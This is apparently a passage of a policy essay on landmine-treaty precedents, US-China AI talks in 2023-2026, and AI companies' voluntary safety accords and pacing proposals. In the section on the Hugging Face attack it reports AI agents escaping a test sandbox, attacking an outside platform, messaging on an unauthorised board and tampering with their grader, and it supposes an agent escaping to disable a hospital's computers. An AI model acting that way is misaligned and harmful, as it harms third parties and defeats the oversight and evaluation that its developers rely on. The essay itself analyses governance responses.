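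The United States offers some evidence for the argument. On the day he refused to sign, Clinton promised to end the use of antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea by 2003 and to expand American mine clearance. He is unlikely to have set such a deadline without the pressure from Oslo. But no treaty bound his successors, and in November 2024 the United States decided to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on American use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

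The evidence for Russia is weaker. It stopped exporting certain mines in December 1994, before the Ottawa process began, and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. About 35 countries are now outside the treaty, and the Monitor names only four that recently used antipersonnel mines, with the United States a possible fifth. Many of the others were not fighting a war, so the low number is weak evidence of restraint.

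### The withdrawals

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty, the first members to do so. They cited the security situation in their region, and all five are on or near Russia's borders. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Poland's planned acquisition equals more than a quarter of all the mines that members have destroyed.

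Their doubts were not entirely new. Four of the five had attended the Oslo negotiations only as observers, and Finland had refused to sign the treaty. All five joined later, when a Russian invasion seemed less likely.

The negotiators had tried to stop countries from leaving when they most wanted to use mines. Withdrawal takes six months, and a country that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The rule did not restrain the five, who left while still at peace. Ukraine could not leave during its war with Russia, so in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty. Human Rights Watch calls the suspension unlawful, but Ukraine has made and used new mines. Humanity & Inclusion, a charity in the campaign, complained that most members failed to defend the treaty when they met in Geneva that June.

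### Why mines were easier than missiles

Most governments in 1997 could give up mines without losing much. Their armies had other weapons, and a neighbour that secretly kept a few thousand mines could not use them to destroy cities. A heavily mined country also gained from clearing its own fields whether or not the United States signed. Members could therefore accept a treaty that had weak inspections and that some powerful states had not joined.

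The few countries that lead in a strategic technology each fear falling behind the others. If 120 states without nuclear weapons had banned them in 1946, the United States would have kept its bombs and the Soviet Union would have gone on building one. Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons later tried something close to this when they, too, went ahead without the major powers, and no country that has nuclear weapons has joined. Non-nuclear states could at least amend the superpowers' draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but the countries that wanted a ban on mines in 1997 owned many of the mines themselves.

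Public pressure and a coalition of willing governments produced the landmine treaty without the great powers' consent. They also persuaded some hesitant US allies to sign. But they could not persuade governments that considered mines essential to their defence, such as Clinton's in 1997 and Poland's in 2025. Both governments could put their own armies' needs first without permission from the treaty's members.

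## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The landmine ban took effect without the major powers, but an agreement on advanced AI could achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. Their governments began to discuss the dangers of AI in 2023, under President Joe Biden. The talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, but resumed in 2026. By early December 2026 they had produced an understanding about nuclear weapons, a promise by the two governments to warn each other of emergencies, and some spoken assurances with no published text.

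### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met at an estate in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. The two sides authorised further talks between officials.

Those officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, meaning systems that their developers can no longer control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed this as almost theoretical. The Chinese soon turned to export controls, the American rules that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Gorbachev had similarly tied missile cuts to limits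 on SDI, but at Reykjavik both sides wanted to discuss both subjects.

Two officials from the Biden administration still disagree about why the Geneva meeting went badly. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, thinks Chinese leaders did not expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so the American warnings seemed irrelevant to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that they were so uninterested or so unaware of the risks. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely. If Remler is right, some of the indifference in Geneva was a bargaining position.

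### The understanding on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much larger promise because command and control also includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, gives the narrower version, which covers only the final decision. Under that version, software could still generate the warning of a missile attack, and a president might have only minutes to question it before deciding how to respond.

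The understanding required very little change from the United States, since the Pentagon had already made human control of such decisions its policy in 2022. Neither side proposed a way to verify the other's compliance. Sullivan still valued it as "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they preferred a hands-off approach to AI and did not seem particularly interested.

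### Mythos and the revival of talks

In the spring of 2026, Trump's officials became interested in talks after the American company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both governments had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May.

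The evidence that Mythos changed American policy is fairly good. Sullivan said that it had changed the administration's attitude within weeks, and serving officials gave the same reason for the change. There is less evidence that it changed policy in Beijing. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", but they do not make foreign policy, and the reports of official alarm in China come largely from Americans.

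Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another explanation that May. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think the two countries would be talking if China were ahead. The American lead may have made Washington more comfortable with talks, but it can't explain their timing, because the United States was also ahead in 2025, when it showed little interest. By the time Bessent spoke, his department was helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses that models like Mythos could exploit, which may partly explain why a finance minister took charge of the subject.

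Stan (2026) reported that Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in a first round of talks in Beijing in May but signed nothing (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Seth (2026) reported that in June Bessent again called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI (*America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

### A dialogue and an incident channel

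Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. The meeting was mainly about trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI only in its last sentence. But according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the Americans had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, which presumably meant the first under Trump, since officials had met in Geneva two years earlier.

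Trade negotiators had direct access to both presidents, which the Geneva delegations may have lacked. But they also brought AI into a negotiation over tariffs, farm purchases and chips, where either side could delay progress on AI safety to win concessions on the other issues.

Trump gave a different impression in public. On 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Late the next day the White House announced two results:

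- The countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI.
- They would create a channel for communicating about SI incidents.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called it a dialogue on "AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This difference is a reason to be careful with one government's account of what both have accepted, even though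 the name itself hardly matters.

The governments also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Beijing presented it as one part of a wider system, and Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Washington wanted a limited arrangement between two countries, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

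### Shenzhen

Bessent discussed the next meeting in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American group. He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

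On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to rent advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

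Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had gone further. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first described the agreement as meaning that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A commander who approved an attack and then let software choose the targets would satisfy the second description but probably not the first.

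VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described, or he may have made a general remark that Bessent reported as a more specific one. The leaders could have published something. The same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that promised dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

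TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard because satellites, which could count missile launchers in 1972, cannot show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply accepted it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then still be involved in every decision, as Bessent wanted, but would have little influence over the outcome.

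Trump had resisted guardrails on AI for months, but at a press conference on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on the technology. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The position in early December 2026 was roughly this:

| | Status | What was missing |
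|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed by Biden and Xi in November 2024 | Any means of checking |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Accepted by both governments | Commitments beyond exchanging views |
| Incident channel | Announced by the White House in September | A public definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent in November | A published result |
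| Humans involved in major military operations | Reported by Bessent | A written text, definitions and monitoring |
| "Joint guardrails" | Announced by Trump | Content and a timetable |

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange promised for November separately or whether the presidents' conversation replaced it. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

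### The unofficial dialogues

Private groups began discussing AI before the two governments did, and they have put more in writing. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led it at first. In 2024 the participants published a glossary of AI terms so that both sides would use the same words to mean the same things. The glossary was a modest step, but officials would need something similar before they could agree on what to report to each other.

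Henry Kissinger, who had been writing about AI since 2018, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, aged 100. That October, he and the political scientist Graham Allison published an article in Foreign Affairs urging Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers of AI at their summit in California. The presidents did so a month later. Kissinger may have influenced the agenda, since he had better access than any scientist in these dialogues and the article appeared shortly before the presidents met. But both governments were already preparing for the summit, and AI had been in the news all year, so they could easily have put it on the agenda without him. Showing that he influenced them would require evidence from an official who changed the agenda because of the article or a conversation with him.

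The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to Pugwash. They bring together leading computer scientists, among them the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The group has agreed on a series of public statements:

- At Ditchley Park, England, in October 2023, it asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
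- In Beijing in March 2024, it proposed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities.
- In Venice in September 2024, it called for agreements on emergency preparedness, for developers to show that their models are safe, and for research into how countries could verify each other's claims.
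- In Shanghai in July 2025, it repeated the call for red lines that others could verify and asked for more research into keeping AI under human control.

The scientists agreed on far more than their governments have. They didn't have to defend chip controls or satisfy an army, so agreement was easier for them, as it was for the six Pugwash scientists who proposed black boxes in 1962. They fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community quite well, and some of them hold advisory posts. Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026, but as co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, not on behalf of the dialogues. Yao is well known to the Chinese leadership, and Xi wrote to him in June 2024, but the letter was about education and praised his 20 years of teaching in China.

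Similar wording in official statements is weak evidence that the scientists influenced them. Bengio told the Security Council that AI must remain "under our control", and the next day Xi said at the White House that AI must stay under human control. Roytburg observed that Xi's words closely echoed those of several speakers at the Council. But a Pakistani minister had used nearly the same language in that debate, and the phrase is now so common that Xi's speechwriters could have found it almost anywhere. The timing of the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is also weak evidence that the Brookings-Tsinghua group had influence, because the understanding's central idea was already American policy.

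No unofficial AI dialogue has yet produced a document like Yakovlev's 1987 memorandum, which named the American visitors and passed on their arguments the day before the Politburo acted. Such documents usually become public decades later, if at all. For now, the revival of official talks looks more like a response to a new AI model than to any of these texts.

### Why both governments held back

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". American officials have given them reasons to think so. In May, Bessent said the United States would set AI rules based on its own practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude, as Soviet diplomats did from the Baruch Plan, that the leading country wanted to write the rules while it was ahead.

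The new restrictions on renting chips supported this view, since they came three days before the presidents met. On 1 December China's commerce ministry said the rules were an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. The ministry also complained about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. In Washington the same day, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Colby may have been sincere, but the chip rules probably made a stronger impression in Beijing than his statement did.

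American officials are mostly afraid of losing their lead. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. On that view, the first country to build AGI could use it to improve its AI too quickly for others to catch up. Even a short delay might then decide the outcome, so a limit with the same terms for both countries would help the country behind much more.

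Some Americans also distrust China as a partner. They think it presented itself as the weaker party, won concessions, and left American companies at a disadvantage, both when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it made a cyber agreement with President Barack Obama. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of large campaigns to "distill" American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this.

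Scott Kennedy, an adviser on Chinese business and economics at the same centre as Mehta, suggests that China is focused on spreading AI through its factories and the rest of its economy rather than on building AGI. If he is right, China would give up little by accepting limits on AGI, and the Americans have less to fear from a pause than they think. But US officials cannot check whether he is right. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that many people in the American AI industry think AGI will be so important that China must be secretly building it too.

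Each government's caution reinforces the other's. Washington treats its chip controls as protection for its lead, and Beijing treats them as proof that talk of safety is insincere. An American negotiator could offer to relax the controls in exchange for strict limits on dangerous models, but would have to explain to Congress why China should have better chips. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China might accept that arrangement for emergencies, since a warning about a dangerous accident helps both countries whoever is ahead. It has much less reason to accept limits on what each side may build while the United States keeps its advantage.

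Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the two countries can agree on. He argues that China is reluctant to accept limits because it is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. This is a good argument against expecting a treaty soon, but it is weaker as a forecast, because few people in 2025 would have predicted even the September announcement.

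### What an incident channel would need

Supporters of the channel compare it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev, however, could be fairly sure of knowing if their own forces had launched a missile. A president today might not know that a private company's AI system had broken into a foreign network, and the company might not know either.

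If an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, escaped an American company's test environment and shut down the computers of a hospital in Shanghai, the US government would have to hear about it from the company before it could warn Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the channel would carry only what companies chose to disclose, and a company facing lawsuits would have good reason to delay disclosure.

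Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. A low threshold would produce too many minor reports and expose details of each country's models, while a high one might delay a warning until it was too late. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country, as when agents built with OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack on a hospital. Triolo's rule would require a warning as soon as the agent entered the Shanghai network, whereas Chan's might let officials wait until the computers failed.

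The channel would also need people who can understand the message, and Triolo suggests a dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutes. In the hospital case, they would need to tell their counterparts how to recognise and block the agent, ideally within minutes, without revealing how the model works. He expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well each side protects such information.

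The Chinese side would find it hardest to decide whether to believe the warning. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could use the channel to call it an accident, and the victim would have only the attacker's logs as evidence. Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems. That would work only if both sides answered, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

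A first exchange about recent incidents would still be worth having, and several experts who spoke to VOA hoped for about that much. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the easiest start is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. The American and Chinese armed forces have been holding similar talks about ships and aircraft. In November 2026 their officers met in Washington to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, but by early December they had not finished their memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times attributed the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

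## AI company leaders as parties to an agreement

In 1946 the US government owned the atomic bomb, the plants that made it and most of the secret knowledge behind it. The executives on Lilienthal's board advised on technology they did not own, and Oppenheimer could not have withheld any bombs if the government had ignored him. Today private companies own the most capable AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, can postpone training a new model without government permission. He also explains the dangers to politicians and lobbies for particular laws that he would have to obey if they passed.

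The chemical executives who helped design weapons inspections also played several of these roles. The chemical treaty left most of their business alone, but limits on advanced AI would apply to the main products of Anthropic and OpenAI. The leaders of these companies can carry out part of an agreement before any government acts, and they have a large financial interest in its terms.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

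In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a general declaration, but much of the discussion took place in closed sessions. On the second day, company leaders met a smaller group of governments, without China, and supported a plan for governments to help test new models before release. In late 2024 the British and American safety institutes tested some models from Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but they needed the companies' cooperation and could not have stopped a release.

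Companies made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including one from China, agreed to publish safety plans before a summit in Paris the following February. Each company would state in its plan the level at which it considered a model's risks intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Most of the best-known American signatories had published a plan by the deadline, but Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft and several other companies had nothing. In a statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the companies' commitments but said governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans.

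It is much harder to tell whether the companies followed their plans. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, acknowledged that such plans were often vague and gave little justification. He defended them as first drafts that companies could try out and improve, as they do with their products. He suggested that critics ask how often a company revised its plan and whether it settled the open questions. This is a sensible way to develop rules for a new technology, but it does little to hold companies to a promise, because a company can hardly breach a vague limit and can relax one it wrote itself.

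### The Hugging Face attack and the call to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 AI agents escaped from the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. About 95 percent of the agents were running an unreleased research model. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training.

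The attack gave politicians a concrete example of a danger that Chinese delegates in Geneva had dismissed two years earlier as almost theoretical. Hugging Face was a victim and had not agreed to take part, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* called the episode a joint project with OpenAI.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, responded on 12 September by calling on the industry to slow down. He gave the attack as one of his two reasons. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build better AI, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An extra year or two before models became critically powerful, he thought, could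 greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the access of an employee. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These could range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

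Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and said his company would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Their quick agreement was striking because the three men compete for the same customers and staff, but it covered little of the plan. Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

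The July attack probably changed Amodei's view of how fast AI should advance more than his view of regulation. In 2023, he had asked the Senate for controls on AI development. In June 2026, a month before the attack, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* backed binding rules for the most advanced models. Pressure also came from inside the companies. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

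Neither the US nor the Chinese government accepted the call to slow down. Within three days, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a critical opinion piece in The New Indian Express. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In China, Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back the country's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei and Altman also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, after Trump, the person they most needed to persuade, had already responded.

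### The White House Accord

In June Trump had ordered a less demanding, voluntary scheme under which the government would examine advanced models before release. By early July his officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to a Financial Times account cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The accord of 29 September probably grew partly out of these talks.

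Trump hosted a large group of technology executives for lunch at the White House that day. He and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

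The accord is one page long and has four main commitments. On 3 December, the companies' representatives met members of a government task force and set target dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Commitment | Target |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
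| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the company's board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January to review compliance |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. None of the four commitments would require a company to slow its research.

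Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no formal means of enforcement (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. Amodei was cautious even on the day of the accord, telling reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

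On 4 October Trump created the task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and has no background in the technology industry. Another leader, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and much of competition law. The FTC is investigating several AI companies, so the signatories are dealing with an official who could also take action against them. The force is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump said its main task was to keep the United States in the lead.

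The dates make the accord easier to check than the Seoul pledges, since by February outsiders should be able to see whether each company has an auditor and a board committee. They will learn less about how good the auditor is. The companies will hire their own auditors and may prefer lenient ones. Anthropic had proposed a remedy in a draft legal framework. Developers would have to use evaluators with no financial ties to them, and a system would rate the evaluators and assign them to companies. The Decoder reported that this was meant to prevent "evaluator shopping".

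### Could the companies slow down together?

Some supporters of pacing hope that agreement among rival companies will make government action easier. Officials could turn practices the companies have tested into law, and opponents would find it harder to claim that the rules would destroy the industry. Chemical companies helped win Senate votes in this way in 1997.

The idea of pausing together is older than Amodei's essay. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work, and other developers would hear of the failure and pause similar work. They would resume only once adequate precautions were in place.

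American competition law makes agreements between AI companies to slow development risky. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that each would wait 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor, a court might treat this as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act can prohibit. Either company could lawfully decide to wait on its own. Holland & Knight find that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection, and suggest involving the government or asking Congress for a new exemption. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to make an agreement. Amodei accepted in his essay that some coordination would need government support.

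Each company would also have to believe that the others were waiting. The New Indian Express describes a model of a race between two competitors, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In one of its four cases, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. If this case describes the American companies, evaluators with the same access as employees could help by telling each company what the others were doing.

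In another case, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. The newspaper argues that Amodei's essay assumes China would do this, since he wants tighter chip controls to protect the American lead while companies slow down. But in the model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not make it more afraid. By that reasoning, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing might achieve more than the controls. The model simplifies a great deal, though, and chip controls could still give American companies more time to wait safely.

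A limit on the pace of self-improvement would be hard to verify between countries. Amodei compares it to the missile limits of the 1970s, but satellites would be little help because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, but China is unlikely to admit American evaluators, and American companies would probably object just as strongly to Chinese ones.

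Trump is a more immediate obstacle. On the day he signed the accord, he said "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology, and added that he had not wanted to cooperate much with China because the United States was ahead. The companies' leaders cannot exempt themselves from the Sherman Act or sign a treaty. Their agreement could reassure a president who already wanted limits, but so far it has not persuaded Trump to support them.

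### Does self-policing keep out the law?

Some critics fear that voluntary promises will replace legislation. A politician who opposes a bill can say that the companies have already agreed to audits and that Congress should wait for the results. Trump has come close to this argument by praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger.

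The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This commits nobody to a law, but it would make it awkward for a signatory to argue later that audits were unreasonable. Federal legislation had largely stalled before September, so the accord did not defeat a bill that was about to pass. Its effect on law may become visible only in 2027, after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests that they could pass a bill without Trump's support. But Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

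Some companies have asked for binding rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as those of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access.
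- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argued that the public would be endangered if even one company retreated from its voluntary promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the federal rules, neither of which a company would be likely to request if it only wanted to forestall regulation.

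According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei's plan is more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, but Amodei considers a halt impractical and undesirable. If Congress takes up the subject, the companies' plans may become the moderate option between a ban and no law, which would give company leaders considerable influence over the details.

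### The cartel objection

The well-known answer to Trump's question about why an industry would seek its own regulation is what economists call regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in the 1970s that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. An established company can afford lawyers, auditors and long delays, so rules that require them may keep out smaller rivals. Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to build such a "moat".

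The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies the argument to Anthropic. It argues that pacing would protect the leading companies from newcomers and perhaps from open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. It also questions the independence of the evaluators. METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine says that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Karnofsky also wrote the 2024 defence of company safety plans. The article also says Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If those figures are right, Accenture would have a strong reason to please Anthropic.

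The objection that regulation would protect leading AI companies from competition applies better to some of Amodei's proposals than to others. A 60-to-90-day wait would mostly delay the companies with the strongest models, and a start-up with a weaker one could use the time to catch up. Anthropic also says its proposed legal duties would apply only to developers whose models could cause a catastrophe. The objection is stronger against regular risk reports and audits, which would cost a newcomer nearly as much as a large company once its models became that capable. An exemption from competition law would be riskier still if companies used their safety meetings to discuss prices or release dates. Congress could limit the exemption to safety measures and let a public body choose the evaluators. It would also have to decide whether the rules were needed, which it could learn little about from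 the companies' motives.

### Have the companies slowed down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have done some of what their leaders called for. OpenAI paused training after the July attack, and on 28 September, the day before the accord, it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

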